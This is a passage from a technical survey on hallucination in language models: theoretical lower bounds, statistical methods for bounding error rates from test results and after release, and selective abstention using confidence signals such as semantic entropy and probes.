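Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with simple models that choose each item in a film record, such as the director or year, using only the item before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This rise of half a point per point is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose. They did not check the inequality itself, because the size of each effect varied widely between models.

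They then trained small language models on invented biographies and deliberately made them miscalibrated. For T5-Small, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times each near the end of training, and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, repetition late in training increased hallucinations, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8–10%. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial products. The experiments support the idea that rare facts cause hallucinations and that a model can avoid some hallucinations by giving up calibration.

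Miscalibration alone is not enough to eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, consider a model's innovation rate, the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. If all the training data are true, a model that hallucinates must innovate. They prove that a model that innovates also almost always hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated, provided that true statements are rare and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This explains why repetition could help in the earlier experiment, since repetition pushed T5-Small towards facts it had already seen.

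Knowing that a model sometimes hallucinates is of little use to a deployer, since this is true even of a model that does so once in a trillion answers. Das and Srivastava therefore bound the rate separately. Suppose that at most 1,000 of the million possible statements a model has not seen are true. Their bound implies, with 95% probability, that at least 98% of the model's innovations (the unseen statements it produces) are false. If 5% of its outputs are innovations, it then hallucinates at least 4.9% of the time. More training data does not help if the model continues to innovate at the same rate.

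Their assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, because a model can often produce a correct sum it has never seen. Das and Srivastava also ran an experiment in which innovation closely tracked hallucination, but it used simple models trained on about 2,350 customer reviews, and the judges decided whether each output could be a review, not whether it was true. They acknowledge that the relationship may not hold for modern language models.

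### How a finished product can escape

Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for calculations, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, so by their inequality it must be badly calibrated. Post-training, in which developers turn a base model into an assistant, can also worsen calibration. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4 was well calibrated before this stage and less so afterwards.

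In *Answer or Abstain*, Jiang (2026) calculates how often a system must abstain to avoid every error on questions with two possible answers. If the answers are unrelated to each other, the abstention rate in the worst case equals the missing mass. With a missing mass of 20%, the system would answer about 80% of questions. When the answers follow a pattern, avoiding every error can require much more abstention. Suppose a system sees points labelled as inside or outside an unknown rectangle and must label new points. Jiang cites a 1995 proof that no finite number of examples is enough to do this usefully without ever making an error, although a system that may occasionally be wrong can learn the task from a modest number. A deployer who insists on zero errors may therefore get far fewer answers than one who accepts a very low error rate.

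A system that only repeats stored answers is also less useful. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Bowen Xu, 2025) gives the example of a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself. Nobody would want it to answer "I don't know" when asked for 1 × 2.

Retrieval can supply facts that the model did not learn in training. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given, because software could check the output against the document and remove the mistakes. An AI scribe is given the whole consultation, so the argument about facts seen only once in training does not explain why it invents an examination. Better engineering might prevent that. But even with retrieval, a system can still produce statements found in neither its training data nor the searchable documents,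 which Das and Srivastava treat as one body of text.

### Whether unavoidable errors can be negligible

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, give a different argument that every language model will hallucinate, however its developers train it. They use computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. Since every program has a finite source code, we can in principle list all possible language models, and all possible prompts too. They then imagine a world in which the correct answer to the tenth prompt is something that none of the first ten models outputs, and the same pattern holds at every other position in the list. The tenth model is then wrong on the tenth prompt and on every later one, and every other model likewise makes infinitely many errors.

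Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the proof but deny that it matters in practice. An infinite set of prompts can have a tiny total probability. If users send the first prompt half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on, all the prompts after the twentieth together make up about one query in a million. A model could fail on all of them and still be reliable. *Hallucination is Inevitable* itself concedes that it offers "little insights from the probabilistic perspectives".

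Suzuki and colleagues then prove that a developer can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, whatever the true answers are, given enough correctly answered training prompts from the same distribution as users' prompts. Their proof uses a program that memorizes every example and returns a blank for anything else. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the prompts. With 27 symbols, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. They acknowledge that the requirement can be huge, and show that no method can do much better without assuming something about language. Their result refutes the claim that computability makes frequent errors unavoidable, but it doesn't show that anyone can collect enough data to make errors rare.

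Bowen Xu replies that users' questions will not keep matching the training data, because the world changes and people find new uses for a system. Under those conditions, no finite experience can guarantee correct answers. This is a good reason to distrust a promise of negligible error, but it does not establish how often errors will occur. A product could abstain on unfamiliar questions, though Xu's example of 1 × 2 shows why it should not always abstain.

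Even if facts never changed, the missing mass might shrink very slowly as the training text grows. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant share of the distinct items appears exactly once, however large the collection gets. The singleton rate is the share of all mentions that are of facts appearing only once. If the same pattern holds for facts, and the number of distinct facts grows as the 0.8 power of the number of mentions, cutting this rate from 20% to 1% would take about three million times as much text. A base model's hallucinations could therefore become negligible in theory, given unlimited text, but remain common even after training on all the text that exists.

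### What a lower bound tells a deployer

A deployer can rarely calculate any of these bounds for a commercial model, because the calculation requires the training data. The theory still helps predict where errors will concentrate. A hospital should expect more errors about a local clinic's opening hours or a newly approved drug than about normal body temperature. The hospital can sort its logged questions by how widely the necessary facts are documented, test the obscure ones separately, and supply the facts they require from a database where possible.

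The theory gives a lower bound on the hallucination rate of a base model, not of a finished product. A product that searches or abstains may have a rate well below that bound, but the rate may also be high where the bound is close to zero. Kalai and Vempala argue that most published papers appear many times in training data, in citation indexes and on authors' web pages, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. However, every model that Topaz and colleagues tested invented some references.

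## Upper bounds on an average rate from test results

A deployer has to test a particular product to find out how often it hallucinates, because the rate can't be worked out from theory. The test result gives an upper bound, which is the highest error rate at which the system could plausibly have done as well as it did by luck. A 95% confidence bound excludes every error rate at which a result at least that good would occur less than 5% of the time.

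### The exact bound

Clopper and Pearson published the standard method for right-or-wrong results in 1934. If a system makes $k$ errors on $n$ independent cases, the upper bound $u$ is the error rate at which it would have exactly a 5% chance of making $k$ errors or fewer:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

With no errors, only the first term remains, so $(1-u)^n=0.05$ and

$$u = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

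The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

To show that a rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 cases with no errors, 473 with one, 628 with two or 1,049 with five. A lower standard requires far fewer cases. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 cases with no errors, or 77 with one, are enough to show a rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

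A test that allows no errors will often reject a good system. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the system has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without an error. With 1,049 cases and five errors allowed, its chance of passing rises to about 57%. *Available Guardrails* (2026) recommends calculating this chance before collecting labels, and warns that the necessary sample grows rapidly as the true rate approaches the limit.

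These calculations treat every label as correct. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adapts them to an imperfect judge, but its method may lose precision when failures are rare.

### Hoeffding's inequality

The exact method works only for yes-or-no results. An inequality that Hoeffding (1963) published in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* covers any score with a known minimum and maximum, such as the share of false claims in an answer. For scores between 0 and 1, with observed average $\bar x$ and true average $\mu$,

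$$P(\mu-\bar x\ge t)\le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives an upper bound of $\bar x+\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$. This is simple to calculate, but it takes a very large number of test cases to show that a rate is low.

| Rate to rule out | Exact method, no errors | Hoeffding, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 cases | about 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 cases | about 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 cases | about 150 million |

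Hoeffding's margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a limit ten times lower takes 100 times as many cases. The formula must also hold for systems that are wrong half the time, whose results vary far more than those of systems that are rarely wrong.

The same 1963 paper has a sharper bound that takes the average into account. If every observed score is zero, this bound reduces to $(1-u)^n$ and needs no more cases than the exact method. If a wrong answer can cost at most $10,000 and 10,000 tested answers cause no loss, the simple formula limits the average loss to $122 per answer, while the sharper one limits it to $3.

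### Error bars on small tests

Many testers calculate an error bar from the normal distribution instead:

$$\hat p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

Miller (2024) recommended this formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, when most AI developers reported test scores without error bars. It works well with thousands of questions. But if a test finds no errors, $\hat p$ is zero and the error bar has no width, as if the true error rate were certain to be zero. A system with a true error rate of 1% would make no errors in 37% of tests with 100 questions.

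The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of systems whose accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval because the exact method usually gives a wider interval than necessary. For a safety limit, though, the extra width is worth having. After 300 clean cases, the Wilson upper bound is 0.89%, compared with 0.99% for the exact method. But a system with a true rate of 0.9%, just above the Wilson bound, would produce 300 clean cases 6.6% of the time, more than the 5% the tester meant to allow.

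### Related test questions

All these formulas assume that each test case is separate evidence. Questions about the same drug, like those from one conversation, do not meet this assumption. If cases come in groups of $m$, and the results within a group have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the measured rate is larger by a factor called the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The usual error bars did not widen in the ten-template case, so they contained the true score only 51% of the time. With a correlation of about 0.74,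 the design effect is about 7.7, so those 100 problems give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

The effect can also be small. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Qiu found a correlation of only about 0.04 between tasks from the same software project. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random.

Miller addressed this by calculating standard errors that allow for the groups. According to *evalci* (2026), these can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. However, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on them still missed the true value too often when tests were small. Qiu had more success estimating the correlation from earlier results and widening the error bars to match, which raised the 51% to at least 93%.

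A test with no errors can't show how errors cluster, so the tester can count groups of questions instead of single questions. Suppose a hospital tests 30 conversations of ten questions each and finds no errors. The exact upper bound on the share of conversations with an error is 9.5%. The share of questions with an error can't exceed the share of conversations with one, so the same bound applies to questions. The tester would need other evidence that errors don't cluster to claim the 1% bound that 300 unrelated questions would justify.

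*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses this cautious method. Each test input contains about 43,700 events, and a system passes an input only if it reads every event correctly. Passing 299 inputs in a row means reading about 13 million events correctly, but the paper claims only that the system would pass at least 99% of new inputs.

### Bounds for each domain

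A system with a low overall hallucination rate can still have a high rate in one domain, as with the hospital system that got 40% of rare-disease questions wrong. To bound the rate in one domain at 1%, a tester needs 299 cases from that domain with no hallucinations. AA-Omniscience has about 71 questions on each of its 42 topics, and even a perfect score on 71 questions gives a bound no lower than 4.1%.

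Testing more domains also makes it more likely that at least one with an unacceptable error rate will pass by luck. Suppose a deployer tests 42 domains with 299 cases each and approves the system for every domain where it makes no errors. If the true error rate were 1% in every domain, each would have about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be about 88%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among the 42 domains, so each test may wrongly pass with a probability of at most 0.05/42, or about 0.12%. Each domain then needs 670 clean cases, because $0.99^{670}\approx 0.0012$. This raises the total from 12,558 cases to 28,140, but gives the deployer 95% confidence in all the approvals together.

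A deployer who will launch only if all 42 domains pass doesn't need the correction. If even one domain has a rate above 1%, that domain will fail its test, and so block the launch, at least 95% of the time, so 299 cases per domain are enough. But this rule would also block nearly every good system. A system with a true rate of 0.1% in every domain would pass all 42 tests only about once in 290,000 attempts.

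Holm's method is a version of Bonferroni's that is slightly less demanding because it relaxes the standard for the remaining tests each time one passes. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (2026) applied it to software that chooses which model answers a question. Of the 1,772 deployments that passed exact tests with Holm's correction, two missed their targets.

Pooling the domains gives a much lower bound, but only on the average error rate across them. If a model made no errors on 3,000 questions spread evenly over 42 domains, that bound would be 0.1%. It applies to users who ask about all the domains equally often. An average of 0.1% could still come from a 4.2% error rate in one domain and no errors in the others, so pooling gives no better bound for that domain than its own 71 questions do.

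A tester who uses results from other domains to learn more about one domain has to assume that the domains are alike. A hierarchical model estimates how much error rates vary between domains and adjusts each domain's estimate accordingly. Suppose results from other domains suggest that error rates follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has an average of 1%. This is equivalent to 99 extra clean cases. A new domain with 71 clean cases of its own would then have a bound of about 1.7% instead of 4.1%.

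This bound depends on the assumption that nothing sets the new domain apart. That might hold for two similar clinics, but not for rare diseases, where a hospital has good reason to expect more errors. Bowyer and colleagues recommend treating a benchmark's sub-tasks separately, and warn that prior information without a sound basis can bias the result.

### Very rare failures

For some errors, even 0.1% is far too high. If an assistant answers a million questions a year about drug doses, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 wrong answers. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million test cases with no errors, and ruling out one in a billion takes about 3 billion.

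Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in airliners. Suppose software has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and an observer had no prior opinion about its reliability. They calculate the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours as

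$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

If $t=t_0$, this probability is one half. To have even odds of another billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure, which takes about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still take 114 years.

An observer with a favourable prior opinion needs less testing, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that anyone can justify a strong enough prior. If a developer had used the same methods on ten earlier products and all had met the requirement, the probability that the next one would meet it would be 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that it would not. Backup programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, much as language models do, which limits how much they help. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the software, which may not match the real world. Combining all this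 evidence justifies more confidence, but still far less than is needed for the airliner requirement.

Extremely reliable software may exist, but Littlewood and Strigini conclude that nobody could know it was that reliable until people had used it for a very long time. One way to avoid this problem is to design the wider system so that safety does not depend on such reliability. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The Taiwanese hospitals that display vital signs directly from the record, instead of having a model write them, follow the same principle.

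Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their argument still valid after 20 years, though they denied having set any fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt was now whether the test could detect a failure. The same doubt applies strongly to language models, because a developer could generate 3 billion answers but would then need a judge that almost never misses a false one.

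Analysis can replace some of the testing when part of a product is ordinary software. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, prove that certain inputs can't cause a failure, then sample only from the rest. In their example, a fault can affect only 0.57% of inputs, so each test drawn from those inputs counts as much as about 176 tests drawn from all inputs. Their tool analyses simple programs, not language models, but a hospital could still use the idea for questions its product answers by database lookup.

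### Forecasting failures from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For each test question, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model will produce a particular harmful output. A question with $p=1\%$ will usually look safe if a tester asks it once, but it would produce the harmful output on average once in every 100 attempts.

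They convert each probability into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which is higher for riskier questions. If $Q(n)$ is the score that one question in $n$ exceeds, extreme value theory predicts that for a broad family of distributions the highest scores will roughly follow a straight line:

$$\log\frac{1}{n}\approx aQ(n)+b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten riskiest questions in the test. They then extend the line to forecast the risk of the worst question in a much larger set.

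They tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In a wider comparison of test sizes and models, the share of forecasts that were this close fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

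These forecasts help developers find risks to investigate, but they are not upper bounds, because they come with no stated confidence. They assume that the line continues beyond the test and that future questions come from the same source as the test questions. The line is fitted to only ten points, so an unusual test set can change the forecast considerably. Jones and colleagues checked deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, while a popular chatbot may receive billions of questions.

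The method has another limitation for hallucinations. A model that always gives the same wrong dose for one obscure drug, and is always right about the others, produces no near misses, so the method has nothing to extrapolate from unless the test includes that drug.

Measuring a very small $p$ also takes many samples if the tester simply repeats the question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead uses importance sampling, which steers the model towards the harmful output and then corrects for the steering. If steering makes an output 100 times as likely, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of an occurrence.

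### Updating a bound after release

After release, a deployer can keep labelling a random sample of real answers and tighten the bound. The exact method must be changed to allow this, because it assumes that the tester chose the sample size in advance. Suppose a tester plans 299 cases but, on finding one error, extends the test to 473 and passes the system if there are no more errors. Each sample size is correct for a single test at 95% confidence if it is fixed in advance. But with two chances to pass, a system with a true error rate of 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

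More frequent checks make the problem much worse. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated a comparison of six equally good models with 200 checks. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly ranked some models above others in 30–51% of runs. A method designed for continual checking did so in 1.6%.

Many such methods work like a bet. To test whether the hallucination rate is below 1%, the tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that it is. Each sound answer multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99, a gain of about 0.8%, and each hallucination multiplies it by 0.2. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

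$$0.99\times\frac{0.998}{0.99}+0.01\times 0.2=1,$$

so the bet is fair. At any higher rate, the tester loses money on average. Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes as the formal basis for this kind of monitoring, limits the chance that such a bet will ever reach 20 units to one in 20. The tester can therefore look after every answer and stop on reaching 20 units, with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. This takes 373 clean answers instead of 299, and each hallucination adds about 200 more.

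Making the same kind of bet against every possible rate gives a confidence sequence, a bound that the tester can update after each answer. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses earlier models' results to choose which questions to ask, with the aim of tightening the bound faster.

A bet in the other direction can serve as an alarm that goes off when the money reaches 20 units. If each hallucination doubles the money and each sound answer multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a system whose hallucination rate stays at or below 1% has at most a 5% chance of ever setting off the alarm. A system with a 2% rate would set it off after roughly 800 labelled answers on average, and one with a 5% rate after roughly 130. The alarm will take longer if the system works well for a long time before it deteriorates, because the money will have shrunk by then.

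Replacing the model requires new evidence because, as *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out, a threshold calibrated for one model provides no guarantee for its successor. The paper proposes an alarm that remains valid through such updates if the operator sets each version's permitted error rate and the next bet before the next question arrives.

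## Abstaining to keep the error rate below a target

A system that makes too many errors overall may still be usable if it answers only the questions it is likely to get right. This is called selective answering, and it requires a score that ranks answers by how doubtful they are and a threshold beyond which the system abstains. Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong. If all its errors are among the most doubtful 20% of its answers, withholding those answers removes every error, and the system still answers 80% of the questions. If the score is unrelated to correctness, withholding the same number leaves the error rate among the remaining answers at 10%.

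### Confidence signals

The signal that takes the least compute is the probability that the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. A low probability may mean that the model has little information about the fact, but it may also mean that the fact can be phrased in many ways. For example, the probability of one correct answer is split between "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris".

A developer can also ask the model how confident it is, but the confidence models state is often too high, according to research cited in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026). A common alternative, P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true and measure the probability the model assigns to the token "True".

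A developer can also ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Another option is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. A probe requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and customers of closed commercial models usually don't have that access.

### Semantic entropy and repeated falsehoods

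The best-known measure of agreement is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested on models from 2023. Their software samples about ten answers to a question and groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. In the simplest version, if $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the score is

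$$-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

Ten answers with the same meaning have a semantic entropy of 0, even if their wording differs. If six answers share one meaning, three share another and one has a third, the entropy is about 0.9. Ten answers with different meanings have an entropy of 2.3. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Arbitrary errors like this raise the entropy because the answers differ in meaning.

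Researchers usually summarize an uncertainty score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning.

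A falsehood that the model repeats every time scores zero, just like a fact it always gets right, because all the answers fall into one group. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured it on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model got wrong, and separated the errors that recurred every time from those that varied. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models and two sets of questions.

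| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The probes had an advantage here because Tan and colleagues trained and tested them on the same kind of question. When they trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on the other, its AUROC for repeated errors was only 0.69 to 0.79.

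Larger models made fewer of the errors that vary, but about as many or slightly more of the errors that repeat. If newer models follow the same pattern, checking for agreement will miss a growing share of the errors that remain. A second model can help, since it often makes different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

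Repeated errors also limit how far a threshold can lower the error rate. Suppose a model gives consistent answers to 500 of 1,000 questions, and 60 of those answers are wrong. Even the strictest threshold on semantic entropy, which accepts only answers that score zero, leaves an error rate of 12%. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found a similar limit when Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions. With entropy-based scores alone, they could not get the error rate below 15% without abstaining on nearly every question.

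Adding a probe to semantic entropy lowered the minimum error rate that abstaining could reach. The best single signal was semantic entropy on Llama 3.2 3B (0.884, against 0.813 for the probe) and the probe on Qwen3 4B (0.888, against 0.844 for semantic entropy). Combining the two signals usually helped because they were only moderately correlated. But on the hardest medical questions, adding the probe did not reliably bring the error rate closer to its target. Phillips and colleagues tested only small models, so the size of these effects in the largest models is unknown.

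### When an answer is worth giving

C. K. Chow formalized the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970. Suppose a right answer is worth $g$, a wrong one costs $L$, and abstaining costs nothing. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it is worthwhile on average when $pg > (1-p)L$, or

$$p > \frac{L}{L+g}.$$

If a right answer from a pharmacy's chatbot saves $1 of staff time and a wrong one costs $49, the chatbot should answer only when it has more than a 98% chance of being right. If turning a customer away also costs the pharmacy $5, the threshold falls to (49 − 5)/50, or 88%.

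Kalai and colleagues propose writing this rule into tests. Each question would include a confidence target $t$ and the scoring rule: a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and an error loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The penalty is one point at a target of 50%, three at 75% (their paper misprints this as two) and nine at 90%. Substituting $g=1$ and $L=t/(1-t)$ into Chow's rule gives $p>t$, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the target.

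Ordinary marking doesn't penalize errors, which amounts to a confidence target of zero and makes guessing the best strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts one point per error, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%, far below what the pharmacy needs.

The rule works only if the estimate of $p$ is accurate. Terven and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-14B with thresholds of 65% and 85%, and averaged the answered shares. When they used P(True) directly as the probability, the system answered 71.0% of questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and got 35.7% of those wrong. When they used 500 labelled examples to convert P(True) into a more realistic probability, the answered share fell to 20.2% and the error rate to 23.0%. A separate selector trained on 8,000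 labelled answers improved on the converted probability in both measures, with 30.9% of questions answered and 14.5% of those wrong.

The improvement did not carry over fully to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The selector answered 9.5% of them and got 43.0% of those wrong. Always abstaining would have scored better. The grading was too strict because it required an exact match with a listed answer. Of 62 reviewed responses that had been marked wrong, 40 were right. Correcting these cases preserved the gain on TriviaQA but still didn't show that the selector was better than abstaining on NQ-Open.

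Chow's rule sets a minimum probability of being correct for each answer, while an error target usually applies to the average across accepted answers. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 answers, half with a 0.1% chance of error and half with a 3.9% chance. The average is 2%, so the system meets a 2% target. But the pharmacy needs each answer to have at least a 98% chance of being correct, so it loses money on average on the riskier 500.

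### From a score to a guarantee

A developer can meet an error target without knowing the probability that each answer is right. The confidence score only has to rank answers reasonably well. The developer runs the system on a labelled calibration set, picks a score threshold for accepting answers and counts the errors among those accepted. The exact binomial bound then gives an upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers.

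Suppose the system accepts 600 of 1,000 calibration answers and 12 of these are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, and the 95% upper bound is about 3.2%. The sample size is 600 because the 400 withheld answers provide no evidence about the accepted ones. Certifying a 2% limit would allow at most six errors among the 600, and a 1% limit at most one. A system that accepts only a small share of questions needs a much larger calibration set. If it accepts 5%, the developer must label about 6,000 questions to get the 299 error-free answers that a 1% limit requires.

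This calculation is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. A developer who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes needs the same Bonferroni correction as a tester who checks many domains. Each threshold must then pass at 99.75% confidence, which raises the bound in the example from 3.2% to about 4.2%.

The developer can avoid most of this loss in two ways. One is to choose the threshold on one labelled set and test it once on another. The other is to test thresholds from strictest to loosest, in an order fixed in advance, and stop at the first one that fails. With this stopping rule, every test can use the full 5%.

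Conformal abstention, which Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, instead limits the share of wrong answers out of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. In the example this is 12 of 1,000, or 1.2%. The usual conformal rule adds one to both counts, giving 13/1,001, which meets a target of 1.3%. The rule works because releasing more answers can never reduce the number of errors. But a system that answered only 24 of the 1,000 questions and got 12 wrong would meet the same target, even though half its answers were false.

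As the threshold loosens, the error rate among accepted answers can rise or fall, since the next answer may be wrong or right. For this reason, *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) offers only an asymptotic guarantee, which becomes accurate as the calibration set grows but may fail for a small one. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that an earlier method could miss its target even with independent data. That method kept a running total. At a 2% target, each correct answer adds 0.02 and each error subtracts 0.98, so one error cancels 49 correct answers. The method then chose the loosest threshold with a large enough total, which might have been large only by luck.

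Their fix starts from a stricter threshold, certified on separate data, and limits how far the developer can loosen it. Suppose the target error rate is 10% and a developer knows the strict threshold accepts 62.5% of questions with a 2% error rate. With 1,000 calibration examples, their formula allows the developer to consider about 55 more answers, which could raise the share of questions answered to roughly 68%. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold a developer ends up with may still give an error rate above the target.

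### Answered shares at strict targets

A guarantee is of little use if the system must abstain on nearly every question to meet it. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, measured both the error rate and the share of questions answered for seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They ranked answers by semantic entropy, used the exact bound to choose a threshold for targets from 5% to 25%, and repeated the process on 100 random splits of the data. The table gives their results on TriviaQA for the two strictest targets. The error rate is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and "no threshold" is the number of splits in which no threshold met the 5% target.

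| Model | Errors without abstaining | Errors, 5% target | Answered, 5% target | No threshold, 5% target | Errors, 10% target | Answered, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 3.8% | 24% | 34 | 8.6% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 3.7% | 39% | 4 | 9.1% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62% | 0 | 8.8% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 4.2% | 72% | 0 | 9.0% | 94% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 3.9% | 67% | 0 | 9.2% | 93% |
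| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 5.7% | 30% | 99 | 8.6% | 57% |
| Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 3.7% | 57% | 0 | 9.0% | 89% |

Lowering the target error rate from 10% to 5% made most models abstain on an additional fifth to half of all questions. For six of the seven models, using Hoeffding's bound instead of the exact one never yielded a threshold for the 5% target.

When thresholds rarely pass, those that do have often passed by chance. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, a threshold passed for Vicuna-13B at the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits, and the model's error rate in those splits averaged 5.5%. The guarantee limits the probability that a threshold both passes and is too loose to meet the target, so when few pass, most of those can still be too loose.

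Dong and Shinnou's proof also doesn't cover the procedure they used in their experiments. The proof assumes a list of thresholds fixed in advance and a correction for testing many of them. In the experiments, they skipped the correction on the grounds that they were testing thresholds in a fixed order, but that justification requires stopping at the first failure. Their published algorithm instead tries every score in the calibration set and keeps the loosest one that passes. The results are still good evidence that the method usually works on these data.

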